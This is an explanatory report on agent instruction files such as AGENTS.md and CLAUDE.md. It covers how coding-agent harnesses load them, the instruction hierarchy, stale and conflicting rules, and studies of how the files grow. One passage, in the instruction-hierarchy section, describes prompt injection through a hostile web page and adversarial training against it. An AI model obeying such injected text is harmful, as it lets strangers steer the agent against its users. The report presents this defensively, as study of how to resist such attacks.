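# Maintaining agent instruction files: how they go stale, contradict themselves and are repaired

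## What an agent instruction file is and how an agent reads it

An agent instruction file is a text file in a software project that a coding agent reads at the start of every session. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a program built around a large language model. A developer gives it a task in ordinary language, and it edits files, runs commands and tests its changes with little or no supervision. Each session begins with an empty context, so developers use the file to write down what they would otherwise have to explain again, such as how to run the tests or which conventions the team follows. They keep the file in the repository, the version-controlled store of the project's code, and change it through commits, as they do the code.

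Most instruction files use Markdown, which is plain text with light formatting. A short one for an invented Python project, a service that tracks warehouse stock, might look like this:

```
# AGENTS.md

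## Commands
- Install dependencies: `uv sync`
- Run the tests: `uv run pytest`

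## Layout
- API handlers live in `src/api/handlers/`.

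## Conventions
- Use print() for progress messages.
- Run the tests before you commit.
- Change only the files that the task names.
- Add a test for every new function.
- Give variables clear names.
```

This layout is optional, and a file may have any headings its author likes, according to *AGENTS.md*, the website of the most widely shared format. Popular sections cover the project's purpose, build and test commands, code style and security.

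### Formats and adoption

AGENTS.md is the closest thing to a common format. *Lesson 15*, a tutorial on the format, dates it to August 2025, when OpenAI, Amp, Google, Cursor and Factory agreed on one file name to replace each company's separate format. In December 2025 it passed to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is under the Linux Foundation. Codex, Google's Jules, Cursor, Devin, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and goose support it, according to API Evangelist's *AGENTS.md*. Several tools also have their own formats. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, Copilot reads `.github/copilot-instructions.md`, and Cursor reads the files in `.cursor/rules/`.

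Claude Code was late to support the shared file name, AGENTS.md. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation page *How Claude remembers your project* advised teams that already had an AGENTS.md to add a CLAUDE.md that imports it. In *I don't want AGENTS.md*, Sarajčić (2026) quotes the September 18, 2026 announcement that version 2.1.277 would read AGENTS.md directly. By default, Claude Code does so only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working directory or any directory above it. If a developer adds a private, uncommitted CLAUDE.local.md for personal notes, Claude Code therefore stops reading the team's AGENTS.md unless the developer changes a setting. Sarajčić objects that the tools share little beyond the file name. For example, Claude Code replaces a reference such as `@docs/style.md` with the contents of that file, and other agents may not.

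Sharma (2026), in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, counted 1.4 million AGENTS.md files in public GitHub repositories on November 27, 2026, excluding forks and archived projects. The figure was about 20,000 in August 2025, so it grew roughly 70-fold in fifteen months. Because large projects often keep one file per package, the 719,000 files at the top level of a repository, where there can be only one, give a better estimate of how many repositories use the format. There were also 1.1 million CLAUDE.md files, and slightly more repositories have a top-level CLAUDE.md than a top-level AGENTS.md.

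These totals include many small and personal projects. Among the 100 repositories with the most stars on GitHub, Sharma found an instruction file in 52, up from 47 two months earlier; the Linux kernel was among the additions. OpenAI, however, deleted the top-level AGENTS.md from Codex's own repository at the end of September. Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations*, looked at a broader group of serious projects in March 2026. Of 36,710 actively maintained repositories that they classed as engineered software, 4,738, or about 13%, had at least one configuration file for a coding agent. The share is probably higher now, given the growth since.

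Agents also write a growing share of these files. In Sharma's 52 projects, leaving out one outlier, commits that declare an AI author made up 6% of the changes to instruction files in the last quarter of 2025 and 22% in October and November 2026. Any undeclared AI help would make both figures higher.

### How the file reaches the model

A language model takes in text and produces text, and it cannot open a file by itself. The software around it, called the harness, does that. The harness assembles the text that the model receives, carries out the commands that the model requests, adds the results to the text and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting commands and writes a reply. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes it for Codex, and Anthropic documents a similar order for Claude Code:

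1. The maker's own text comes first. It includes general instructions for the agent and a list of the tools that the model may request.
2. The harness looks for a user-level file in the developer's home directory (`~/.codex/AGENTS.md` or `~/.claude/CLAUDE.md`), which applies to every project on that machine. In Claude Code an organisation can place a centrally managed file ahead of it.
3. The harness collects the project's files. Codex starts at the top of the repository and walks down to the directory where the developer launched it, taking at most one file from each directory, as OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* sets out. Claude Code takes the files in the launch directory and in every directory above it.
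4. The harness joins these files in order, from the most general to the most specific, and puts them in a message with the role "user". The developer's typed request has the same role and comes afterwards.
5. The model starts on the task. To see any code, it requests a tool call, for instance a command that prints a source file. The harness runs the command and appends the contents as tool output.
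6. Claude Code also picks up nested files along the way. A CLAUDE.md in a subdirectory enters the context once the agent reads or edits another file there. Codex stops at the launch directory and does not look further down.

The model therefore receives "Use print() for progress messages" as part of the user's instructions before it sees any code, which it gets as the result of a command. Of the two tools, only Claude Code adds weight to the files by how it presents them. Xu and Wu (2026) report in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* that Claude Code introduces the files with a preamble that they "OVERRIDE any default behavior", while Codex only wraps them in a tag that marks them as instructions.

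Guidance differs on what happens when two files conflict. According to the *AGENTS.md* site, the file nearest to the edited code takes precedence, and anything the user types in the chat overrides every file. But when both harnesses combine files, they leave the overridden line in the text. OpenAI relies on later text overriding earlier text. Anthropic used to give project rules priority over a user's personal rules because project rules load later. It has since dropped that assurance from its documentation and now warns that Claude may follow either.

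Codex stops adding instruction files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB, unless the user raises the limit, so a large file at the top of the repository can leave no room for a more specific one in a subdirectory. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per file because agents follow longer files less reliably.

Some instructions do not need to be in every session. A skill is an instruction document that the agent loads only when a task calls for it, such as the steps for a release. Claude Code also has path-scoped rules, which load when the agent works with matching files, such as those under `src/api/`. Both are still text that the model may or may not follow. A hook is a script that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before every commit, whatever the model decides. Hooks, linters (programs that flag faulty or badly styled code) and tests are enforced checks, which block or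 report violations automatically. Few projects set up hooks for their agents. Galster and colleagues found them in 101 of their 4,738 repositories, while 4,463 had an instruction file.

### The instruction hierarchy

AI companies train their models to rank text by its source, so it matters that the file arrives as an instruction and the code as tool output. Researchers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy, an idea Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024. *IH-Challenge*, by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), ranks system messages from the model's provider first, then messages from the application's developer, then the user's messages, and tool output last.

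As a security measure, text from a tool counts for less than the user's request. Otherwise, whoever wrote the text could steer the agent. An agent reads web pages, documents and program output that strangers may have written, and an attacker can hide commands in them, a technique known as prompt injection. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a web page that instructs visiting language models to put a certain link in their replies. The model should leave the link out.

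Guo and colleagues give an exact version of the rule, which starts with all possible replies and goes through the roles from highest to lowest. At each step, B is the set of replies still allowed, and C is the set that satisfies the next role's instructions. If the two sets overlap, the overlap B ∩ C becomes the new B. If they don't, B stays the same and the conflicting lower instruction is ignored. For example, a system message might require valid JSON, a structured data format, while the user wants the word "kiwi" in the answer. A reply can satisfy both, so both instructions apply. If a tool result then contains an instruction to write plain prose, none of the replies still allowed can satisfy it, so the model should ignore it.

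To train this behaviour, the researchers had one model write low-priority messages meant to make another model break a high-priority instruction. They rewarded the second model whenever a small program confirmed that its reply had followed the high-priority instruction. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1% for GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model. Models therefore usually follow the ranking, but not always. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes cases in which a model gives too much weight to the lower-priority request.

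OpenAI gives tool output no authority by default, but makes an exception for coding. A user who asks a coding assistant to build a feature implicitly gives authority to the AGENTS and README files it finds and to relevant code comments, but not to ordinary code. An instruction file therefore has authority even when the agent finds it by using a tool.

According to Xu and Wu, this ordering is why agents tend to follow an instruction file even when the code contradicts it. Their explanation stretches the hierarchy somewhat, because Guo and colleagues define it for conflicting instructions, and a module that uses a logging library is not an instruction. Still, a model trained to distrust commands in tool output may well learn more broadly to treat whatever a tool returns as information rather than instructions.

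### Rules and descriptions

An instruction file mixes rules and descriptions. A rule is an instruction to the agent, such as "Run the tests before you commit". It expresses what the team wants, so reading the code will not show whether it is right. A description is a statement about the project, such as "API handlers live in `src/api/handlers/`", and anyone can check it by looking at the project.

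Many lines both give a command and describe the code. "Use print() for progress messages" is a command, but as Xu and Wu point out, it also records how the code looked when somebody wrote the line. Suppose every module in the warehouse service now sends its progress messages through Python's logging library. If the team moved from print to logging and forgot to update the line, new code should use logging. If the team has decided to move from logging to print but hasn't converted the old modules yet, new code should use print. The line and the code are identical in both cases, so an agent that has only those two cannot tell which to follow. The commit history might settle the question, as might a rationale, which is a note of why the team added the rule.

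### Stale statements, conflicts and surplus rules

A stale statement is a line that was correct when written but that a later change to the project made wrong. If a developer moves the warehouse service's API handlers to `src/routes/` without updating the Layout section, the line about handlers becomes stale. Careful teams also leave stale lines in their files. Supabase, which makes a database platform, moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building user interfaces. Xu and Wu report that for 13 days afterwards, a skill file in its repository still described the dashboard as using React 18.

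In this report, "context rot" means the build-up of stale statements in instruction files, which is how developers sometimes use the term. It can also refer to an unrelated problem, the loss of accuracy in language models when their input grows very long.

Rules conflict when an agent cannot follow them all, whether in every task or only in some. In the example file, "Change only the files that the task names" conflicts with "Add a test for every new function". An agent asked to add a function to `stock.py` has to break one of these rules, because the test belongs in another file. The rules don't conflict in tasks that add no function, so reviewers can easily miss the problem. The instruction hierarchy does not resolve it, because the hierarchy ranks instructions by source and both rules come from the same source. Under the Model Spec, the later of two instructions with equal authority prevails,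 while Anthropic says only that Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

A surplus rule is one that could be removed without changing what the agent does. "Give variables clear names" is probably one, since a current model would do so anyway. A reader has no reason to object to the rule, but it takes up room in every session.

These faults can go unnoticed because a Markdown file has no compiler to catch them. If a developer renames a function and misses a place that calls it, a compiler error or failed test usually reveals the mistake within minutes. The harness passes the instruction file to the model whether or not the text is true, and nothing in the agent checks afterwards that the model followed the rules, as Sharma notes. Commands are a partial exception. If `uv run pytest` stops working, the agent gets an error when it runs the command, but it may find another way to run the tests and leave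 the line unchanged. An outdated convention may cause no error, and the agent may keep writing code that does not match the rest until a reviewer notices.

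## Judging the state of a file: growth, neglect and common faults

A maintainer can learn a good deal about an instruction file from its Git history, before checking any line against the code. Four commands give the basic figures:

```
# every commit to the file, with its date and author
git log --follow --date=short --format='%h %ad %an' -- AGENTS.md

# lines added and removed in each commit
git log --follow --numstat --format='%h' -- AGENTS.md

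# lines and words in the file today
wc -lw AGENTS.md

# commits to the whole project since the file last changed
git rev-list --count $(git log -1 --format=%H -- AGENTS.md)..HEAD
```

The last figure is the most useful sign of neglect. A file untouched for six months may still be correct if the project was dormant too, but if the project had 500 commits in that time, some of them probably changed something the file describes. Counting the rules by hand is also useful. It takes a few minutes, and unlike the line count, the result does not depend on how the author wrapped the text.

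The date of the last human edit is harder to establish because agents edit these files too. Many agents add a line to their commits that names them as co-author. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found such marks on 24.5% of 106,279 commits to instruction files. A commit without a mark may still be an agent's work, because some tools leave none and 7.5% of the repositories with rules on commit messages forbid crediting an AI.

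A file's history can also begin after some of its rules were written. In 396 repositories, Zarzycki found that developers had turned an existing CLAUDE.md into a pointer to AGENTS.md, usually in the same commit that created AGENTS.md. They often moved the text across at that point.

### Typical size and content

Zarzycki's figures are the best available benchmark for size. On October 16, 2026, he listed every public GitHub repository in thirteen programming languages that had at least 1,000 stars and a push in the previous 90 days. Of these 22,854 repositories, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the top level. Among the 89 repositories with more than 100,000 stars, the share was 59.6%. Where a repository had both files, he treated them as one set of instructions to avoid double-counting a file that only points to the other.

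The median set has 818 words. One in ten has fewer than 163, and one in ten has more than 3,010. Zarzycki used language models to split the text into 341,852 statements, about 52 per file. In the average repository, 53% of the statements are rules, 30% are descriptions, and the rest are references such as commands and links. A human reviewer agreed with the models on which statements were rules and which were descriptions in a little over 80% of the cases he checked. He agreed on a statement's subject less than half the time, so the finer breakdown by topic is less reliable.

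Of the statements that tell the agent to do something, 74.0% come with no reason, and only 10.8% of repositories cite an incident or other evidence for any rule. A maintainer who inherits a typical file will have to look for most of the reasons in commit messages, and they may not be recorded there either.

### How files grow

Commits give the most direct evidence of growth. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 10,659 commits to 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories where coding agents had already contributed code. The median commit to a CLAUDE.md added 57 words. For every type of file, the median commit deleted fewer than 15 words. Git records a reworded line as one deletion and one addition, so these deletions include rewording as well as removal.

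Two of the researchers also labelled what each commit did in a random sample of 100, leaving out commits that created a file. A commit could have several labels. Labels for adding instructions came up 78 times and labels for removing them 19 times, while 32 commits changed the wording or scope of existing instructions. The two researchers disagreed on 34 commits, and a third person settled those, so the counts are approximate.

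Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues (2026), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software*, found a very similar ratio in 169 commits to AGENTS.md files, also about four additions to each removal. Of these commits, 78 added instructions to an existing section and 26 added whole sections, while 23 removed instructions and two removed sections. One removal was in rsyslog, a logging system, where a developer wrote that the "Agent shall no longer call stylecheck.sh".

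These proportions describe files that somebody kept editing. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues took their 169 commits from the ten files with at least ten commits each, which were 6% of their files. One of those files, in the neo project, changed 49 times in 19 days. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues drew their 100 commits from all commits after a file's first, so a file with 31 commits had thirty chances to appear and a file with only one had none. A file that nobody edits doesn't grow, but its statements can still go stale.

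*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracks changes to individual rules rather than whole commits. It covers 83 open-source projects whose developers say they built them with an AI-based editor such as Cursor, Windsurf or Kiro. The projects contained 325 rule files with 7,310 rules. The researchers found 1,540 changes to individual rules, excluding punctuation and spacing, of which 296 (19%) were deletions. In most categories of rule, additions made up between half and four-fifths of the changes.

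Rules on some subjects change much more than others. Cai and colleagues divided the number of changes in each category by the number of rules in it and got 39% for business logic, 37% for directory structure and 34% for system architecture, but about 7% for security, performance and logging. So rules about directory structure and architecture are a good place to start a review. Rules such as "use parameterized queries" depend less on the state of the project and can stay correct for longer. Of the 21 changes to security rules, 13 were deletions, but these numbers are too small to support the researchers' view that developers give up on such rules because models follow them badly.

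Commit records and survey answers differ on why developers change rules. Cai and colleagues could identify a reason for 511 of the changes from the commit message or from other files in the same commit. Of these, 29% were made because the project had expanded, 26% to give the agent more background, and only 6% to correct something an agent had done wrong. They also surveyed 99 developers, and 78% chose correcting the AI's errors as a main trigger for editing their rules.

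Cai and colleagues attribute the gap to memory, because a frustrating error is more memorable than a routine addition. There are at least two other explanations. The repository figures are shares of changes and the survey figures are shares of people, so a developer who adds ten rules for new modules and one after a mistake can select both reasons in the survey. Corrections are also harder to trace. A new module appears in the same commit as its rule, but an agent's mistake often happens in a chat session and never reaches the repository. The 6% is probably too low, and the 78% does not mean that most changes are corrections.

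When developers corrected an agent, they added a new rule in 69% of cases and reworded an existing one in 22%. Chakrabarti has separately measured how long rules survive, which none of these studies shows.

### Maintained or abandoned

Published estimates of the share of neglected files, counting those with only one commit as neglected, range from 18% to 64%. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues call the files actively maintained, but *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) concludes from a larger collection that developers rarely revise them. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026), a study of 100 popular projects, found a smaller share of single-commit files than either of the other two studies.

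| Study | Files and projects | Histories up to | Only one commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 325 rule files, mostly small projects built with AI editors | October 2025 | 64% |
| Madatha | 6,145 files, including everything under `.claude/` | June 2026 | 58% |
| Mohsenimofidi and colleagues | 155 AGENTS.md files in mature, popular projects | 2025 | 50% |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | 2,303 main instruction files in projects that use agents | 2025 | 33% to 41%, by format |
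| dos Santos and colleagues | 100 AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md files in very popular projects | January 2026 | 24% |
| Zarzycki | 5,942 sets of instructions in active projects with 1,000 or more stars | October 2026 | 18% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each researcher counted. Madatha included every file of at least 100 bytes under `.claude/`, the directory where Claude Code keeps skills, agent definitions and other settings, but did not include AGENTS.md. Claude files make up 5,441 of his 6,145 files. Only 846 repositories in his collection had any agent configuration, so each contributed about seven files on average. If a team revised its CLAUDE.md every week but never edited its six skills, he would count one maintained file and six neglected ones.

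The studies' figures are much closer when they cover the same kind of file. Copilot has one main instruction file per repository, and 34% of those in Madatha's collection had only one commit, compared with 40% in the study by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues. For Cursor's rule files, Madatha's figure is 63%, close to the 64% that Cai and colleagues found for Cursor and similar editors. Developers appear to usually return to the main file but often leave the smaller files around it unchanged.

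A project's popularity and activity also matter. Half of the projects that Cai and colleagues studied have a single contributor, and 60% have fewer than 50 commits, so there was little occasion to revise anything. Madatha deliberately included repositories with ten stars or fewer, whereas Zarzycki's projects all have at least 1,000 stars and recent activity. Zarzycki also looked only at files that still existed on the day of the census, which excludes any that developers neglected and then deleted. His 18% is therefore a low estimate for open-source projects in general.

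Age also matters, because newer files have had less time to change. Half of the AGENTS.md files that Mohsenimofidi and colleagues examined had never changed, but the format was only a few months old at the time. By October 2026, the share among Zarzycki's AGENTS.md files was 20%. Zarzycki's files were also fairly new. More than three-quarters of his repositories got their first surviving file in 2026, and the median first file was between five and ten months old. Madatha's median was four months. That difference in age is too small to explain the gap between 18% and 58% in the share of files that never changed, which leaves the choice of files and projects as the main explanation.

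A short median time between edits shows that edits come in bursts, but a file may still have gone without attention for a long time. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues report a median of about one day between commits for CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md files, and about three days for Copilot's. This statistic leaves out files with only one commit and the time since each file's last commit. If a developer edits a file on ten consecutive days and then abandons it for five months, the file contributes nine one-day intervals, and the five months are not counted.

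#### GitHub Actions workflows as a yardstick

Whether one commit in four months is too few depends on how often comparable files change. GitHub Actions workflows are a reasonable comparison. These configuration files are stored in the same repositories and tell GitHub which tests and releases to run automatically. The median workflow in Madatha's collection has seven commits, and only 14% have just one.

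But workflows are much older, with a median age of 17 months, so Madatha divided each file's commits by its age in months. He found a median of 0.4 commits a month for agent files and 0.6 for workflows. When he kept only files created since the start of 2024, the workflows' median rose to 0.75.

This adjustment favours the agent files because it counts the commit that created each file. A file untouched since its creation ten weeks ago scores about 0.4, the same as the median. In this collection, 58% of agent files have only that first commit, so if we leave it out, the median agent file has no revisions, compared with six for the typical workflow.

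Even so, a few months without an edit is not unusual for a configuration file. Rostami Mazrae, Decan and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows*, followed the workflows of more than 49,000 repositories from November 2019 to August 2025. Developers changed 7.3% of the files in any given week, and the average time between updates was 159 days, longer than most of Madatha's agent files had existed. A single commit is therefore not enough evidence to call a four-month-old file abandoned.

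The comparison is limited because a workflow that no longer matches the project tends to fail, which prompts someone to repair it. A stale line in an instruction file may cause no error, so fewer commits can mean either that the file needed fewer repairs or that nobody noticed it needed them. People rarely discuss changes to these files. Dos Santos and colleagues found 383 pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review) that touched the files in their 100 projects. Of these, 17 had substantive human discussion of the file, and people raised a problem with its contents in only two.

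### Common faults

Dos Santos and colleagues catalogued six faults in instruction files that commit counts do not show. They call these faults smells, a programmers' term for signs of a likely problem. They searched Google for advice on writing instruction files, read the first 30 results and kept 14 articles, some by companies such as Anthropic and GitHub. They grouped the practices that these articles warn against, then looked for them in the files they had collected from the 100 popular projects in January 2026.

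The researchers used a simple threshold to detect two of the faults. For the other four, they gave each file to a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a description of one fault at a time, and one researcher checked every fault the model flagged.

| Fault | Meaning | Detection | Files reported | Files confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | Style rules that a linter or formatter can check | Model | 62 | 58 |
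| Context bloat | A file so long that it hides the important rules | 200 lines or more | 42 | No separate check |
| Skill leakage | Instructions for rare tasks that load in every session | Model | 35 | 29 |
| Conflicting instructions | Rules that contradict each other | Model | 28 | 16 |
| Init fossilization | A file generated at set-up and never revised | Exactly one commit | 24 | No separate check |
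| Blind reference | A path to a document with no word on why to read it | Model | 16 | 14 |

The paper's headline percentages, such as 35% for skill leakage, are based on counts made before the manual check. The confirmed counts better reflect what the model found correctly, but they may still be too low, because nobody searched the files for faults the model missed. At least one fault turned up in 91 of the 100 files. Such a high rate among popular projects raises the question of how serious the faults are, and the study did not measure whether any of them makes an agent's work worse.

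Some of the examples are convincing. The file for quickemu, a tool for running virtual machines, lists five steps for adding a new operating system. Most sessions don't need these steps, so they would be better in a skill. Of the 29 confirmed cases of this kind, ten concern testing and eight concern workflows such as code review. In another project, the instruction file refers the agent to `docs/plugin-reorg.md` "for details" of a planned plugin system. The agent must either open the document to find out whether it matters or ignore it.

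Lint leakage is harder to judge. The prompt that dos Santos and colleagues published contains the instruction file and the definition of the fault, but not the project's linter settings. The model could recognise a rule that a linter can check, such as "Maximum 80 characters" per line, without knowing whether the project's linter checks it. If it does, the rule is nearly redundant and a maintainer can delete it with little risk. If it doesn't, the limit is stated only in the instruction file, and the maintainer should set up the check before deleting the line. Google's adk-python, one of the projects in the study, later moved its style guide into a skill instead.

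#### The 200-line threshold

Dos Santos and colleagues took the limit of 200 lines from Anthropic's advice to its users and did not derive it from agents' performance. In the sample of Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, the average CLAUDE.md had 287 lines and the average Copilot file 310, so the average file of either kind would count as bloated. Lines are also a poor measure of how much of the model's context a file takes up, because a list of 250 short commands may contain fewer words than 100 lines of dense prose. McMillan tested files of different lengths and layouts and found only limited differences in how well agents complied, according to Cai and colleagues' summary.

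Length is still a useful warning sign, since it is easy to measure and tends to accompany other problems. The percentages that dos Santos and colleagues report imply that 13 of the 16 files with a confirmed conflict had 200 lines or more, compared with 42 of all 100 files. Part of this difference arises because the number of pairs of rules that might conflict grows faster than the number of rules, from 190 pairs with 20 rules to 1,770 with 60. The strongest association they report, that a file with both conflicting instructions and skill leakage has an 83% chance of being bloated, is weaker than it looks because it rests on only six files, five of which were bloated.

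A maintainer whose file passes 200 lines should read it through for task-specific steps that could become skills and for rules that an enforced check already covers, rather than trim it just to get below 200.

#### The one-commit threshold

Init fossilization means that an agent's `/init` command generated the file and nobody revised it. The threshold tests only for revision, so it flags a carefully written file that has needed no change but does not flag a generated file with one corrected typo. Dos Santos and colleagues checked whether the 24 projects were inactive and found that all had later commits. Two had more than 1,500, which makes neglect likely in at least those two. The researchers did not adjust for the age of the files.

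Developers do not seem to neglect generated files more than others. Zarzycki found the typical opening line or headings of an `/init` file in 15.8% of his instruction sets. Developers had edited 82.4% of these after creation, compared with 81.7% of the rest. The comparison does not adjust for age either, and it can miss generated files if someone has removed the typical text.

Many commits don't prove that a file is in good order either. Twenty commits that each add a rule leave the early lines unchanged. It is better to count the project commits since the file was last edited and also check what the file's edits changed. If they only added lines, perhaps nobody has reread the rest. The catalogue has no specific entry for stale statements, so a file can pass all six tests and still give the wrong directory for the API handlers.

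### Compliance after a rule changes

Cai and colleagues tried to find out whether updating a rule affects the code by comparing up to five commits before each rule change with up to five after it. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each relevant commit complied with the rule, and the researchers inspected the results. Average compliance rose from 49.14% to 72.13%, a relative increase of 47%. The paper gives the increase as 22.99%, but that figure is the difference in percentage points.

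The average covers 160 of the 1,540 changes. The researchers excluded deletions, rules whose effects a simple script could not check, and rules with no relevant commits before or after the change. The result therefore applies best to concrete rules, and even among these it varied widely. Compliance with rules on managing dependencies rose from 33% to 98%, while compliance with rules on project documentation rose only from 34% to 40%. In a random sample of 30 excluded rules, the researchers found an average rise of 19.84 points, so the selection may not have inflated the overall figure much.

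A larger problem is that a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the rule caused the improvement. Suppose the team behind the warehouse service replaces print with the logging library. One developer converts the modules and, in the same commit, changes the line in AGENTS.md to "Use the logging library for progress messages". Earlier commits that used print now count as violations, even though the rule did not exist yet, while later commits follow the new convention. Measured compliance would therefore jump even if no agent had ever read the file.

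The timing of the rise fits this explanation. Compliance was highest, at 76%, in the commit that changed the rule, although much of the code in that commit must have been written before the new wording. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have adjusted the code by hand in or around the same commit, and they present the result as a trend over time, not as proof of cause.

Developers also tend to write a rule just after something has gone wrong. The commits before the change are therefore likely to be worse than usual, and later ones would improve somewhat even without the rule. Separating these effects would have required a comparison group, such as similar projects that had the same problem but didn't change their rules. A replay test, which runs the same task with and without the rule, measures the rule's effect more directly.

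Four and five commits after the change, compliance had fallen back to about 65%, still above the 39% to 50% of the earlier commits. Cai and colleagues suggest that the agents' attention to the rule weakened as the context grew, or that the rule began to go stale. A simpler explanation may be that the averages at different points do not cover the same rules, because some rules had fewer than five later commits and not every commit is relevant to every rule.

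*How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (Voria, Cannavale and colleagues, 2026) is a plan for a study that should fill some of these gaps but has no results yet. The researchers intend to classify the changes in the collection of more than 10,000 commits that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues assembled. Earlier researchers labelled 100 or 169 commits. The new study will use the established categories of software maintenance, including corrective changes, which repair faults, and adaptive changes, which respond to changes in the surroundings, such as a new version of a library.

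They will then examine the code that agents committed between successive changes to an instruction file. They plan to measure its size, complexity and how strongly its parts depend on each other, along with the share of commits that fix bugs. This would show whether, for example, corrective changes to the file tend to precede simpler code or fewer bug fixes. They also want to learn whether corrective changes cluster at particular stages of a project, and they will account for differences in repository size and activity.

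The study will have no randomly chosen comparison group, so it can find associations but, like the work of Cai and colleagues, will have difficulty establishing cause. The bug-fix measure needs particular care because developers often fix a bug long after it was introduced. A window with many fixes may therefore reflect code that agents wrote under an earlier version of the file.

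## Why rules are added and seldom removed

Developers usually add a rule because the agent has just done something wrong and one more line may stop it from happening again. Anthropic advises users to add to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when they retype a correction from the last session. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company used to encourage people to press a single key, #, in Claude Code to write a line straight into the file. Of the 99 developers Cai and colleagues surveyed, 48 chose "add rules only when AI makes mistakes" as one of their ways of writing a rule file.

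Someone who considers deleting a rule months after it was added can see the rule but not the incident that prompted it. Deleting a rule that still prevents a failure will let that failure return, perhaps weeks later and in a colleague's session, while deleting a surplus rule only makes the file slightly shorter. Leaving the rule alone is easier, so most people do. Of the 511 rule changes that Cai and colleagues could explain, developers made only nine to prune obsolete or redundant rules.

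*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) builds a theory on this difference and tests it on commit histories and in experiments. Chakrabarti argues that files keep growing because the reasons for their rules disappear sooner than the rules do. He calls the result "catastrophic remembering", a play on catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

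### Why testing one rule at a time can mislead

Anthropic recommends asking of each line, "Would removing this cause Claude to make mistakes?", and cutting the line if the answer is no. This works badly when two rules do the same job. Suppose the warehouse service's file contains both "Run the tests before you commit" and "Never commit code that fails `uv run pytest`". If a maintainer removes either one, the agent still runs the tests because of the other, so both rules look unnecessary. But if the maintainer removes both, the agent may start committing untested code.

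To rule out every such overlap, a maintainer would have to test every subset of the rules. Ten rules have 1,024 subsets, and 39 rules, the median in Chakrabarti's collection, have about 550 billion. This is the exponential amount of testing that Chakrabarti says a safe deletion requires, but it is a worst case. The maintainer can instead delete one rule and keep it out while testing the others. In the example, the remaining rule about tests would then prove necessary. One pass through 39 rules takes 39 rounds of testing.

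Removing rules one at a time may not produce the shortest possible file, though few teams would mind. If rule A prevents two failures, and rules B and C each prevent one of them, a maintainer who tests A first will delete it and keep two rules where one would do. Chakrabarti used this method to check the reference prompts for his experiments. Of 300 instructions, 17.3% made no difference when he removed them individually. Removing all of those together reduced compliance only from 85.6% to 85.4%. However, each prompt had only two or three instructions, so there was less room for overlap than in a long instruction file.

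In practice, testing whether a rule is still needed takes more work than looking up why it was added. An agent may behave differently each time it does the same task, so one good run without the rule proves little. A rule about releases can only be tested on tasks that involve a release. Knowing the rationale reduces the work because the maintainer knows which failure to look for. Chakrabarti treats the effort of deleting a rule as constant once the maintainer knows the rationale. That is reasonable for looking up the reason, but somebody still has to find out whether the failure would happen again.

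### A model of lost reasons

The theory centres on the deletion hazard, written h(a). This is the chance that somebody deletes a rule at a given commit if it has survived until then, where a is its age in commits to the file. Chakrabarti assumes that a careful maintainer deletes a rule only if the rationale is still recoverable and the rule proves to be surplus:

h(a) ≈ ρ(a) × s(a)

Here ρ(a) is the chance that the rationale is recoverable at age a, and s(a) is the chance that the rule is surplus. He takes this general form from research on written rules in organisations. He then assumes that ρ decays geometrically, ρ(a) = e^(−ba), so each commit destroys the same fraction of the rationales that are left. The share of rules that survive to age a is the product of the chances of surviving each commit:

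S(a) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(a))

Fitting to the commit histories gives b = 0.222 and a constant s = 0.072. At this value of b, about 20% of the remaining rationales are lost at each commit, so their half-life is ln 2 / 0.222, or 3.1 commits. The hazard at the first commit after a rule's arrival is 0.072 × e^(−0.222), just under 6%. Hazards at later commits are calculated the same way.

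| Commits since the rule was added | Hazard at that commit | Rules still in the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 89.9% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 86.6% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 82.0% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 76.9% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 74.8% |

The hazard shrinks so fast that survival levels off at 74.5%. About three-quarters of rules are never deleted, however long the file exists.

As a result, the file keeps growing. If a team adds four rules at every commit to the file, deletions rise to about one per commit and stay there, so the file gains about three rules each time and has roughly 150 after 50 commits. In general, if the team adds A rules per commit, the expected size after t commits is close to A × 0.745 × t, which grows linearly without limit. If the hazard had stayed at 5.8%, every rule would eventually be deleted, and the same file would level off at about 70 rules.

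The fit relies on 430 repositories with at least five deletions each. The reported spread implies half-lives between about one and eight commits for roughly two-thirds of them. The parameters are also harder to interpret than their names suggest because the model, taken literally, assumes that somebody reconsiders every rule at every commit. A developer who opens the file to add a line rarely does that, so the fitted s must also reflect how often developers review the existing rules.

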